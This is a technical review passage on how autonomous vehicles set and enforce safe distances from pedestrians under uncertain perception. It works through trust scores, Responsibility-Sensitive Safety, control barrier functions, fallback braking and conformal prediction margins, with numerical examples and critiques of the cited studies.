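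A tracker that deletes unlikely pedestrians can therefore make a serious mistake. In the earlier example of a tracker that allowed for people leaving, the existence probability of a well-established track fell to 11% after three misses. After a fourth, it would be about 1.3%. If the tracker deletes tracks below 10%, the pedestrian disappears from the planner's input after 0.4 seconds of misses. The expected cost of driving on is then about 130, compared with 3.6 for slowing gently. The tracker could instead pass every track to the planner with its probability, and let the planner decide which ones it can safely ignore.

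But the car can't slow down for every faint detection. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) warns that estimates of perceptual uncertainty are often high enough to trigger protective action too frequently. Frequent slowdowns would increase the risk of rear-end crashes. The decision also depends on small probabilities, which are hard to calibrate. If the software treats repeated errors as independent, it may calculate a probability of 0.005% when the true figure is 1%, and the car will drive on when it should slow down.

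The example also exaggerates the risk of waiting when the pedestrian is far away. At 80 metres, a car travelling at 50 km/h can wait half a second before braking and still have 73 metres left, more than three times the distance it needs to stop.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known published rules for safe distances do not use a trust score. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. For a car at speed v<sub>r</sub> behind another at speed v<sub>f</sub>, the minimum distance is

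$$d_{min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{acc}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{acc})^2}{2a_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{max}}\right]_+$$

Here ρ is the response time, a<sub>acc</sub> is the strongest acceleration during that time, a<sub>min</sub> is the least braking the rear car must then apply, and a<sub>max</sub> is the hardest braking it has to expect from the car in front. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

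The last term is zero if the object ahead is standing still. With the earlier values and an acceleration of up to 2 m/s² during the response time, the formula gives 25.7 metres at 50 km/h. This is 2.7 metres more than the basic stopping distance because the formula allows for the possibility that the car might be accelerating when the danger appears.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small distance for the pedestrian's own movement. If someone standing on a residential street accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows at the same rate, they move 0.25 metres in each phase, so the car must be able to stop at least 0.5 metres from where they stood. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, the paper gives roughly 15 metres with the same parameters. The same calculation gives only about 5 metres, so the published figure is either an error or depends on a further assumption.

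The rules also depend on who has priority. If a pedestrian is waiting on the pavement at a red light, the car may pass at normal speed. If she steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. The car must still brake for a pedestrian who enters the road at a safe distance, even if she doesn't have priority. A car that follows the rules can therefore still hit a pedestrian, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if everyone follows them, including the pedestrians.

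This proof concerns the driving decisions, and the distance formula assumes the perceived positions and speeds are correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing errors separately by requiring at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. Later work has tried to account for these errors in the rules themselves. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites several attempts to make the rules tolerate wrong positions and classes. In *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Wu and colleagues propose a version that adapts its parameters to perceptual risk and the driving situation.

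### Ranges instead of single values

*PURSS* (2020), by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, extends RSS to uncertain perception. It measures the uncertainty in the car's world model and replaces each single value with a range that has a chosen probability α of containing the true value. If the estimated speed of the car in front is 30 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1, the range is 29 to 31 at a probability of 68% and 28 to 32 at 95%. An action counts as safe only if it is safe for every value in the range.

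The worst case in the RSS formula is that the car in front is slow, because it can then stop in a short distance. If that car can brake at up to 8 m/s², the required distance increases by 3.7 metres at the 68% level and 7.3 metres at the 95% level.

The same method can set the position margin for a pedestrian. If the position error has a standard deviation of 0.75 metres, as in Griebel and colleagues' simulated sensor, the 95% range is about 1.5 metres either way. If the chance of an error outside the range must be one in a billion, the range grows to about 4.6 metres either way, provided the errors follow a normal distribution. This is a strong assumption, because checking errors that rare would take an enormous number of measurements.

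PURSS handles uncertainty about an object's class by using a broader category. In *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki gives an example where a car detects with certainty that something is blocking the lane but can't determine whether it is another vehicle or a stationary object. The car then has to choose an action that is safe for both, such as stopping. An error is harmless if it doesn't change which actions are safe, as is likely when a pedestrian is 100 metres away and the car reports 103.

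The same logic can apply to doubt about whether the pedestrian exists, but the result depends heavily on α. If the possible situations include both an empty road and a pedestrian, the car must choose an action that is safe for the pedestrian. If the probability that the pedestrian exists is 3% and α is set at 95%, the software could treat the road as empty. With α close to 1, the car would have to brake for very unlikely objects.

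Hoss and colleagues describe a related measure by Salay and colleagues called incurred severity. It compares the worst harm that could follow from the car's perception with the worst harm that could follow from correct perception. Its case study covers only uncertainty about an object's class and leaves uncertainty about the object's existence and position to future work.

Salay and colleagues illustrate PURSS with worked examples. They acknowledge that greater caution may slow the car's progress, and leave the question of how to balance caution and progress to future work. Czarnecki shows how strict the resulting requirements could be. In one example, the car must recognise whether something is blocking the lane and measure its distance to within 5 centimetres, at a level of one in a billion. He concludes that machine learning cannot yet provide the certainty needed for collision avoidance,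 and that it is more useful for anticipating risks further ahead.

### Treating a doubtful cone as a person

Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF Entropy*, tested a simpler rule for doubt about class. SOTIF stands for safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise from a system's limitations even when nothing has broken. They trained five copies of the YOLOv5s detector with different random starting values, and averaged the probability p<sub>c</sub> that the copies gave to each of 11 classes. The uncertainty score is

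$$E = -\sum_c \left[p_c\log p_c + (1-p_c)\log(1-p_c)\right]$$

The score increases by 10% of its original value for each copy that doesn't detect the object. Suppose the average probabilities are 0.5 for a person, 0.5 for a traffic cone and 0 for everything else. With natural logarithms, the score is 1.39 if all five copies detect the object and 1.80 if only two do.

When the uncertainty score is below 1.2, the planner uses the detected class. Between 1.2 and 1.6, it treats the object as a pedestrian, whatever the detected class. Above 1.6, it also adds 8 metres to the length and 1 metre to the width of the zone it tries to avoid. The zone is a penalty that rises as the car approaches, so its size is not a strict minimum distance. Its characteristic size is 8 by 0.5 metres for a cone, 15 by 1.5 metres for a pedestrian and 23 by 2.5 metres for a highly uncertain object, so the zone never shrinks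 as uncertainty rises.

Peng and colleagues tested the rule on a street cleaner whose striped uniform made him look like a traffic cone when he bent over. In one video of 538 frames, the warnings were correct 97.7% of the time. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult images, the system identified perceptual risk with 90.0% accuracy and had a false-alarm rate of 10.8% for highly uncertain objects.

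They then fed detections from the videos into a test that connected real control hardware to a simulated car travelling at 54 km/h, with the cleaner 30 metres ahead. In one case, the detector first reported a cone and later a person, with high uncertainty throughout. A planner that used only the detected class drove past him without moving aside, while the planner that used the uncertainty score steered around him. When the detector reported a person with low uncertainty, both planners behaved similarly.

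At that speed, the earlier formula gives 26.3 metres if the detection is certain and 33.8 metres if the car takes half a second to confirm it, excluding any position margin. The car therefore could not have confirmed the detection and still stopped in time, which makes it valuable to respond to doubt immediately. But the comparison covers only four cases, and Peng and colleagues had not yet tested the system on the road.

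The score is also much more sensitive to doubt about an object's class than to doubt about whether the object exists. If only one copy detects an object, with a probability of 0.5 for a person and 0 for every other class, the score is 0.97 with natural logarithms. This counts as low, even though the object could easily be a false detection. Peng and colleagues also calculate how much an object's position varies between copies, but they don't use this to set the size of the zone.

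### Measuring the position error

Zhang (2024), in *Dependable Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles Considering Perception Uncertainties*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, concentrates on errors in the reported positions of pedestrians. Zhang models them separately for different zones around the vehicle, using detailed maps and a method called polynomial chaos expansion. This method represents an uncertain quantity Y as a sum of polynomials Ψ<sub>k</sub> of uncertain inputs X:

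$$Y \approx \sum_k c_k\Psi_k(X)$$

With suitably scaled polynomials, the first coefficient c<sub>0</sub> is the average error and the squares of the others add up to the variance. If the coefficients are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres, the average error is 0.2 metres and the standard deviation is 0.5 metres. A margin equal to the average error plus two standard deviations would then be 1.2 metres.

Zhang tested the model, and a procedure for updating it when conditions change, in simulation and on real recordings made in sunny and snowy weather. He describes the model's accuracy as promising. A fixed margin based on sunny recordings might be too small in snow, so updating the model matters as much as the initial estimate.

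The thesis then uses the position uncertainty in a decision model that weighs the possible outcomes, much like the expected-cost example. The vehicle can stop or go, and it can drive normally, lower its maximum speed, or lower its maximum speed and enlarge the buffer around obstacles. Zhang reports that this improved safety in simulations of unexpected pedestrian behaviour, such as starting to cross and then turning back, and on real recordings in changing weather. Because the larger buffer is only used with a lower maximum speed, the improvement can't be attributed to extra distance alone.

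## How does a controller use a trust score to keep its distance?

A controller can use a trust score to change how far the car stays from a pedestrian or how quickly it may approach. The car must be physically able to make either change, which is difficult to do if trust falls when the pedestrian is already close.

### A gap that grows as trust falls

The simplest rule adds distance to a minimum gap as trust falls. Li, Yu and Lu (2026), in *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning*, apply it to a driverless truck that follows a truck with a human driver:

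$$d = d_{min}\,[1 + \kappa(1 - T)]$$

T is the following truck's trust in the human driver, which depends on how consistently and lawfully that person drives. The minimum gap d<sub>min</sub> is the distance the truck travels in one second, and κ is 0.5. At 100 km/h, the gap is 27.8 metres at full trust and 41.7 metres at zero trust. In one simulation, T drops to about 0.3 for half a second, and the gap grows from about 28 metres to 37 or 38.

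A real truck could not fall back that quickly. If it braked at 6 m/s² while the truck ahead kept a constant speed, the gap would grow by only 0.75 metres in half a second. The simulation leaves out this limit because it treats the desired gap as the actual gap.

When the detection is certain, the minimum distance to a pedestrian could be the 23.0 metres that a car needs at 50 km/h. A trust score of 0.3 would raise this to 31.1 metres. But the rule does not connect κ to the size of the detector's errors, so an engineer would have to choose κ from measurements.

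A program can also learn how trust should affect distance. In reinforcement learning, it tries many actions in simulation and receives a numerical reward for good results. For example, at a junction where a central computer tells vehicles when to cross, the program could learn how much space and time to reserve around each vehicle. Trust here means how reliably a vehicle obeys instructions. The reward would rise with traffic flow and fall with collisions, so vehicles that often disobey would tend to get more room. A learned rule is not guaranteed to work in situations missing from the simulation.

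### Control barrier functions

A required distance does not determine how fast the car may approach it. Engineers often handle this with a control barrier function, a function h that is non-negative as long as the car is safe. Suppose a car drives straight towards a standing pedestrian, D is the distance between them and R is the distance the car must keep. The simplest choice is h = D − R. The states with h ≥ 0 form the safe set, and at every time step the controller has to choose a command that satisfies

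$$h(t+1) \geq (1-\gamma)\,h(t)$$

where γ is between 0 and 1. If D is 20 metres and R is 2.5 metres, h is 17.5. With γ = 0.1, h must be at least 15.75 after the next step, so the car may approach by up to 1.75 metres. At a distance of 10 metres, it may approach by only 0.75 metres. The permitted step shrinks as the car gets closer, and h never becomes negative. A larger γ lets the car approach faster and brake later. In continuous time, the condition is that h may fall no faster than α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe set, the car may therefore come no closer.

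This works only if the car can carry out the commands. At 50 km/h and 3 metres from the pedestrian, h = D − R is still positive, although a collision is unavoidable. A better function also subtracts the braking distance:

$$h = D - R - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a deceleration of 6 m/s², h is 1.4 metres when the car is 20 metres from the pedestrian. At 18 metres, h is −0.6 metres, so the car can no longer stop 2.5 metres away.

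Many designs use the barrier function as a safety filter. Another controller proposes a command, and if that command violates the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest one that doesn't.

### Model predictive control

A safety filter that considers only the next step may react late. Model predictive control instead plans a short stretch of driving. The controller predicts where the car would go under different sequences of commands and penalizes each sequence for things such as harsh braking or leaving the lane. Among the sequences that satisfy all the constraints, it picks the one with the lowest penalty. It applies only the first command, then measures the situation again and makes a new plan.

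Ejaz and Inoue combine the two methods. Their controller applies the barrier condition to every pedestrian at every step of the plan, so two pedestrians and seven steps give 14 constraints. It assumes that each pedestrian keeps moving at a constant velocity. To test how far ahead the controller has to plan, Ejaz and Inoue ran a simple simulation with two moving pedestrians, whose trust scores were 1.0 and 0.3. With a one-step plan, the vehicle violated the safety distance. With two or three steps, it kept the distance but did not consistently give the less trusted pedestrian more room. It needed four steps to do both.

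### Trust in an attentive pedestrian

The 2024 journal version of Ejaz and Inoue's paper defines the trust score as the system's confidence in a pedestrian's attentiveness. The score does not measure how well the detector works, and the controller takes the pedestrian's position and speed as given.

The score combines three cues from camera images. The first is phone use, which a neural network recognises. Ejaz and Inoue trained the network on a set of 13,866 pedestrian images, 3,770 of which showed someone using a phone, and it classified 93% of the test images correctly. The second is eye contact, which an existing network infers from 17 points on the body. The third is how much these points move relative to the pedestrian's bounding box from one image to the next, on the assumption that a steady posture indicates attention. In the driving simulations, the cues have weights of 0.4, 0.5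 and 0.1 respectively.

The software then feeds the combined score S into the running-average rule described earlier, with settings that never let trust fall. Trust starts at 0.55 × S and rises by 0.08 × S with each image. For an attentive pedestrian whose S stays at 0.9, trust starts at 0.50 and reaches 1 after eight more images, while for a distracted one whose S stays at 0.3, it starts at 0.17 and reaches 1 after 35. Trust therefore also depends on how long the pedestrian has been in view, and it can eventually reach 1 even for someone who never looks up from a phone.

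Trust does not change the distance R, which stays at 2.5 metres. It changes γ, the number that limits how quickly the car may approach:

$$\gamma = 0.08 + 0.55\,\tau^2$$

Ejaz and Inoue's barrier function is h = D² − R². The table shows how far the car may approach in one step if it drives straight at the pedestrian.

| Trust τ | γ | From 20 metres away | From 5 metres away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.80 m | 0.15 m |
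| 0.5 | 0.22 | 2.27 m | 0.43 m |
| 1 | 0.63 | 7.67 m | 1.37 m |

The larger distance from a distracted pedestrian is a side effect of the rule that the car may approach her only slowly. Under this rule, the controller's objective favours steering around her early. If the car had no room to steer, it could still slow down and come within 2.5 metres of her.

Ejaz and Inoue tested the whole system in CARLA, a driving simulator. They allowed for a 100-millisecond delay before the car's state reaches the controller. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time. In the first test, an attentive and a distracted pedestrian stood 8 metres apart, 28 metres ahead of the car, and the car's straight path ran midway between them. The car passed closer to the attentive pedestrian and kept the safety distance from both. As it steered away, the distracted pedestrian left the camera's view, so the software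 could no longer update her score.

In the second test, a pedestrian moved towards the car's path at 0.1 metres per second, much slower than normal walking, once while attentive and once while distracted. The smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian was larger in the distracted case. The preprint plots the distances in both tests but does not list their values. Because the pedestrian moved so slowly, the test shows little about someone who steps out suddenly.

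### Scoring the detection instead

An engineer could replace attentiveness with detection reliability and keep the rest of the controller. The car would then approach slowly when a detection is doubtful, giving the detector more frames to confirm or correct it. But a slower approach does not correct a wrong position. If the controller places the pedestrian 1.5 metres too far away, the car can stop 2.5 metres from the reported position and be only 1 metre from the person. Doubt about position should therefore increase R, while doubt about whether the object exists or is a pedestrian could reduce γ.

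A missing detection causes a bigger problem, because the controller applies its constraints only to pedestrians on its list. As trust in a track falls, the controller drives the car more cautiously, but if the tracker then deletes the track, the constraint disappears and the car may accelerate. To prevent this, the tracker must keep sending the pedestrian's predicted position to the controller when the detector misses the pedestrian several times in a row.

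When the score measures confidence that a pedestrian is present, caution should also increase with the score. *Shared Situational Awareness Using Hybrid Zonotopes with Confidence Metric* (2025) combines observations from several vehicles and a roadside unit into a single confidence value that a pedestrian is on a crossing, and the car stops when this value exceeds a threshold. The car stopped in all three simulated cases, even when the sources disagreed about the pedestrian's position. If an engineer used the same value in Ejaz and Inoue's formula, the car would approach faster as confidence that a pedestrian was present increased.

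Another problem with basing the distance on raw detector confidence is that confidence may not match the danger. In robot tests with 973 detections, *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) found that confidence depended on the class of object instead. A margin that shrank as confidence rose would have given the smallest buffer to the closest and most safety-critical class. The software treated the roughly 9% of detections with no usable confidence as maximally uncertain, because discarding them would have removed real obstacles.

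### When trust falls near a pedestrian

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and is 27 metres from the woman at the kerb. It needs 23.0 metres if the detection is certain, so h is 4.0 metres. If the detection then becomes doubtful, the required distance rises to 31.5 metres and h falls to −4.5 metres, even though the car is still 27 metres from her. The barrier function's guarantee applies to a car that starts inside the safe set, and this car is now outside it.

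In Ejaz and Inoue's controller, a lower trust score would shrink the set of permitted commands, but the safe set would stay the same because R is fixed. At 50 km/h, the car covers 1.4 metres in each 0.1-second step. From 20 metres away, a trust score of 0.5 permits this, but a score of 0 permits only 0.80 metres. No car can slow down that much in one step, so the optimisation has no solution, even though the car could still stop in 16.1 metres if it braked at once.

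Ejaz and Inoue avoid the problem by only letting trust rise. They explain that falling trust could leave the car outside the safe set, and that a sudden change in the constraints could cause drastic commands. But if the trust score measures detection reliability and can only rise, it can't reflect a drop in reliability. If low sun began to blind the camera, the score would stay high and the car would keep approaching the pedestrian at the speed allowed in good light.

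Uncertainty can also make a plan impossible without a sudden drop in trust. The further ahead a controller predicts, the less certain the positions of other road users become, and the more room it requires around them. In *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that this clearance can exceed the width of the road. They instead calculate the collision probability before planning. If the probability is at most 1%, the car may use its whole lane. Otherwise, the software marks out a rectangle that ends before the area the other vehicle is likely to cross, and the planner keeps the car inside it.

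In simulated encounters between two vehicles at a junction, this method had no collisions and always found a plan. A planner that ignored uncertainty collided in 36% of runs, and one that built the probabilities into its constraints collided in 10%. The tests did not include pedestrians. A rectangle always contains a straight path to its far end, but a fast car may not be able to stop before reaching it if the rectangle shrinks late.

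### Getting back to the required distance

One remedy is to limit how fast the required distance may grow. Let T be the time the car travels at full speed before braking, and m the position margin. With h = D − vT − v²/(2a) − m, braking at the full deceleration a changes h at the rate

$$\dot h = aT - \dot m$$

The speed cancels out because braking reduces the required braking distance exactly as fast as the car uses up the road. With a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the margin can grow by up to 3 metres per second without making h fall. At that rate, adding a 1.5-metre margin takes half a second, during which the car keeps a smaller margin than the evidence calls for. A lower limit on the margin's growth rate would allow gentler braking but prolong this shortfall.

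*Safety for Time-Varying Parameterized Sets Using Control Barrier Function Methods* (2025) addresses the general problem of keeping a vehicle inside a safe set that changes over time. *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (2026) addresses how to bring a vehicle back when it is already outside the set. The designer chooses a path for h that reaches the safe set at a specified time, and the controller makes h follow it. Chen, Cassandras and colleagues tested this method in simulation on connected vehicles merging at a roundabout.

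In the example with the woman 27 metres away, h would have to rise from −4.5 metres to 0. Full braking at 6 m/s² achieves this in about 0.75 seconds, when the car is 18 metres from her and its speed is 34 km/h. If h rises steadily over one second instead, the car needs to brake at about 5.5 m/s², and over three seconds it can start by braking at about 4.6 m/s². This works only if the required distance shrinks as the car slows. If the required distance were fixed at 4 metres, a car that had already stopped 3 metres away would have to reverse.

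Another common remedy is to allow a violation but penalise it. The controller adds a variable s for the missing distance and includes a penalty such as ws² in the total it minimises when planning. It can then find a plan even when it can't keep the full distance, but the plan depends on the weight w. Suppose braking at 6 m/s² carries a penalty of 36 and would prevent a shortfall of 4 metres. With w = 1, the penalty for the shortfall is only 16, so the controller allows it to avoid hard braking. Raising w to 100 increases that penalty to 1,600, so the car brakes. For pedestrians, w should be high enough that the controller allows a shortfall only when the car cannot prevent it.

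### Switching to fallback braking

A controller can also stop adjusting the distance and hand over to a simple braking programme when trust is too low. Saad Saoud and Ayyash (2026), in *Integrity-Gated Eco-CACC*, do this for a car that adjusts its speed to reach traffic lights when they are green. Their trust score measures whether the car's picture of its situation is consistent, not whether it detects pedestrians. The software compares the car's estimate of its own position with satellite and lidar measurements, and adds penalties for conflicts such as unexpected signal timing or sudden braking by a vehicle ahead. It smooths the total mismatch r, in metres, and calculates

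$$\tau = e^{-r/15}$$

The car brakes at 2.5 m/s² when the trust score is below 0.45, which corresponds to a mismatch of about 12 metres. In the simulations, it switched to braking in four of the seven scenarios and stopped between 15 and 50 metres before the stop line. It did not switch when satellite positioning was noisy or unavailable. When a priority vehicle interfered with the normal signals, the car switched after 8.2 seconds and stopped 50.3 metres before the line.

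Saad Saoud and Ayyash also derive how high trust must be for the car to continue safely. If S is the distance left over after subtracting the fallback stopping distance, the condition is

$$\tau \geq e^{-S/15}$$

A score of 0.14 is enough when the car has 30 metres to spare, but the score must be at least 0.72 when it has only 5. The fixed threshold of 0.45 satisfies this condition only when the car has at least 12 metres to spare. The threshold is therefore less cautious close to an obstacle than the paper claims, and it would have to rise as the distance shrinks.

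The braking also has to suit the distance. At 50 km/h, a car decelerating at 2.5 m/s² needs 38.6 metres to stop. If trust in a detection collapses when the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead and the car starts this fallback immediately, it still reaches her at about 24 km/h. Braking at 6 m/s² would stop it almost 14 metres before her. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), which concerns robots in general, defines a robot as safe as long as it can still return to a trusted recovery behaviour. A monitor must therefore hand over control while the recovery will still work.

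A single threshold can also make the car switch back and forth between normal driving and the fallback when the score hovers around it. Saad Saoud and Ayyash avoid this by continuing the fallback until the car stops, and they leave how it should resume normal driving to future work. A car in a town would need a way to resume, because it can't stay stopped after every brief drop in trust.

### Using the position error directly

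A controller can also work without a trust score if the perception system estimates how large its errors are. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) notes that studies of driving policies usually assume ideal perception. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the barrier condition using the estimated errors. Its system measures how uncertain the reported positions are, but doesn't assess whether the pedestrian is real or attentive.

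The system estimates a pedestrian's position by averaging the positions from a camera, a lidar and radio messages, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. It averages their error distributions in the same way. If the standard deviations along one direction are 0.2, 0.1 and 1.0 metres, the combined standard deviation is 0.32 metres. This is larger than the lidar's own 0.1 metres, so agreement between the sensors does not make the system overconfident.

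The software then draws many possible pairs of positions for the car and the pedestrian and evaluates the barrier condition for each pair. The average over the worst pairs, a measure called conditional value at risk, must satisfy the condition. With 100 pairs and a risk level of 5%, this is the average over the five worst pairs. A command can therefore fail even if it is safe for the most likely positions.

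Chang and colleagues simulated a road user who moves into the car's path at 4.5 metres per second. A run succeeded if the two never touched. The table gives the success rate over 100 runs for an ordinary barrier function, one that uses the combined position, and the full method.

| Conditions | Ordinary | Combined position | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Noisy satellite positioning of the car | 67% | 75% | 97% |
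| The same, with biased radio messages | 92% | 90% | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes from considering the worst cases, since the combined position alone helped in only one row. Oddly, the ordinary barrier function did better when the radio messages were biased as well. The bias may have shifted the reported position in a direction that made the car drive more cautiously. If so, the third row is not a harder test than the second.

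Chang and colleagues also ran the full method on a full-size automated car, which avoided a moving obstacle. This shows the computation is fast enough for a real car, but one demonstration can't establish a success rate. They assume that all three sensors identify and track the same object, which excludes misses and false detections. They also exclude late detections and obstacles that appear suddenly, where the optimisation may have no solution. They call these cases rare and extreme, but these are the cases that matter most when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

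Van Dolderen's (2025) master's thesis at Delft, *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, addresses the opposite problem, a margin so large that a robot can't move. The usual robust method assumes the largest possible position error everywhere. If h can change by at most L per metre of error and the largest error is ε, the controller must keep a buffer of about Lε. The thesis method, CALM-CBF, instead uses the error that the perception system reports for the robot's current location, and calculates L only for places the robot could reach in the next two steps.

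A supervisor program also reduces the buffer and lowers the robot's speed limit when the robot makes little progress near an obstacle. It restores the larger buffer only when the robot is moving well and has enough room. This avoids some of the problems caused by a shrinking safe set, because the supervisor never enlarges the buffer when the robot is too close to comply. A minimum time between changes prevents rapid switching. In one series of runs, longer minimum times cut the number of changes from 56 to 5 but lengthened the trip from 35 to 44 seconds.

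In simulations of a narrow passage, the robust baseline needed 0.97 metres of free space beyond the robot's own size. Using the local error reduced this to 0.45 metres, and the full method reduced it to 0.34. The robot reached the goal only with the full method, and it had no collisions. But when van Dolderen raised the maximum standard deviation of the position noise from 0.10 to 0.15 metres, the robot got stuck again.

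These tests used stationary obstacles and a robot that can move in any direction. Van Dolderen ran each method three times in the narrow passage, but only once per setting in the tests of switching times and noise. The supervisor's rule would also be questionable near people, because reducing the buffer gives up the worst-case guarantee, and a long wait for a pedestrian gives the car no evidence about where she is. The supervisor controls when its own rule tightens, but the perception error can grow at any time. If fog suddenly doubles the reported error beside a pedestrian, the buffer doubles too, and the car can again be closer than the controller allows.

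## Can a distance based on uncertain perception carry a guarantee?

A proof can show that a car will keep a safe distance from a pedestrian despite errors in the car's perception, but every such proof needs an assumption about those errors. Researchers have assumed that the errors never exceed a known size, that new errors resemble recorded ones, or that testers know how often the detector fails at each distance. None of the studies below computes a trust score. One concerns errors in predicting where pedestrians will walk, and the rest concern errors in a vehicle's or robot's own perception.

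### A known limit on the error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapt the barrier function to a controller that has only an estimate of its situation, for example from a camera. Suppose x̂ is the estimated state, including the distance to the pedestrian, and ε is the largest error the estimate can contain. The controller must choose a command u that satisfies

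$$\dot h(\hat x,u) - \epsilon\,(L_1 + L_2\|u\|) \geq -\alpha(h(\hat x))$$

Without the term in ε, this is the ordinary barrier condition applied to the estimate. L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub> measure how strongly an error in the estimated state can affect the condition. The L<sub>2</sub> part grows with the size of the command because such an error can also change the command's effect.

A car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian is reported 30 metres ahead. In the earlier function h = D − R − v²/(2a), the required distance R is 2.5 metres and the deceleration a is 6 m/s². If only the distance is uncertain, L<sub>2</sub> is zero and the car has to brake as if the pedestrian were ε closer. If h may shrink by at most its own value per second, the car must brake at 1.1 m/s² when the reported distance is exact, 1.7 m/s² when it could be wrong by 1.5 metres, and 3.7 m/s² when it could be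 wrong by 6 metres. As long as the car starts with enough room and the error never exceeds ε, the car stays at least 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

Justifying ε is the hard part. Dean and colleagues point out that analyses of machine learning usually concern the average error, while this proof needs a limit on the error in every state in the safe set. They model the limit as Lγ + σ/√n, where n is the number of training examples within a distance γ of the current state. With L = 0.1, γ = 1 metre and σ = 1 metre, 4 nearby examples give a limit of 0.6 metres and 100 give 0.2 metres. An engineer could use the formula to decide where to collect more data. But Dean and colleagues derive it for one class of regression models, and it may not hold for a pedestrian detector.

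The proof also assumes that each sensor reading corresponds to exactly one state. A parked van breaks this assumption, because a camera can record the same image whether or not a woman is standing behind the van.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. A program trained on 800 camera images estimated its position and tilt, and the controller allowed for errors of up to 0.2. The Segway left the safe set with an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside with the new one. However, the largest error in that second run was 0.201, so the proof did not strictly apply. They also describe a version that can always find a command because it may violate the constraint at a penalty, but it no longer guarantees safety.

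### Correcting perception at runtime

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) keep the existing controller and change its input. They first train a Bayesian neural network to estimate the range of true states that could have produced a given perception output. While the car drives, the software finds the riskiest state in this range and passes it to the controller. If the detector reports a car 30 metres ahead in fog and the true distance could be anything from 24 to 32 metres, the controller acts on 24.

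They tested this in simulations of a car following another car in different weather. One network estimated the distance to the car ahead, and another found the lane. The uncorrected system violated its safety requirements in 45 scenarios. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of these (73%) and lengthened the corrected runs by an average of only 2.8%. Miao and colleagues attribute the remaining 12 violations to ranges that did not always contain the true state. The proof depends on the ranges containing the true state, and the researchers can check this only against data.

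A missed pedestrian would be harder to correct. When the detector outputs "no pedestrian", the range of possible states would still have to include a pedestrian on the road, so the car would slow down whenever the road looked empty.

### A margin from recorded errors

Conformal prediction replaces the absolute limit with a statistical one. An engineer runs the finished detector on new labelled cases, records the position error in each and sorts the errors by size. Suppose there are n = 999 errors, and the engineer accepts a chance α of 1% that the next error will exceed the margin. The margin is then the error with the rank

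$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil = \lceil 1000 \times 0.99\rceil = 990$$

If the 990th smallest error is 1.8 metres, the margin is 1.8 metres.

Adding the next error to the 999 recorded ones makes 1,000. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest, in which case it doesn't exceed the margin.

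This argument does not require the errors to follow a normal distribution, unlike the earlier calculation of a 4.6-metre range. But the smaller the accepted risk, the more recorded errors it requires. A 1% risk requires at least 99, and a risk of one in a billion requires almost a billion.

*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the boxes that a detector draws. A box has four coordinates, so each coordinate gets a quarter of the accepted risk. With 999 errors and a total risk of 1%, the margin for each coordinate is the 998th smallest error.

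They also compare a fixed margin with one that adapts to each detection. For the adaptive one, they divide every error by the detector's estimate of its uncertainty before sorting. If the ratio at the required rank is 3, a detection with an estimated uncertainty of 2 pixels gets a margin of 6 pixels, and one with an uncertainty of 10 pixels gets a margin of 30. On three collections of driving images, adaptive margins increased intersection over union by up to 19% compared with fixed ones. They also reduced the interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and intervals that don't contain the true value, by up to 39%. Coverage, the share of true values inside the intervals, did not get worse.

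A margin in pixels has to be converted to a distance on the road, and the result depends on how far away the pedestrian is. For the camera in the earlier example, an error of 5 pixels at the pedestrian's feet changes the estimated distance by about 6 metres if she is 40 metres away, but by 0.3 metres if she is 10 metres away.

Dong, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*, connect such a margin to a controller. Their software fits an ellipse or ellipsoid around the sensor points from each obstacle. For each calibration case, it calculates the factor by which the fitted shape must grow to contain all the true points. The factor at the required rank is Δ, and the software stretches every new shape by √Δ in each direction. With Δ = 2.25, a shape that extends 0.4 metres from its centre grows to 0.6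 metres.

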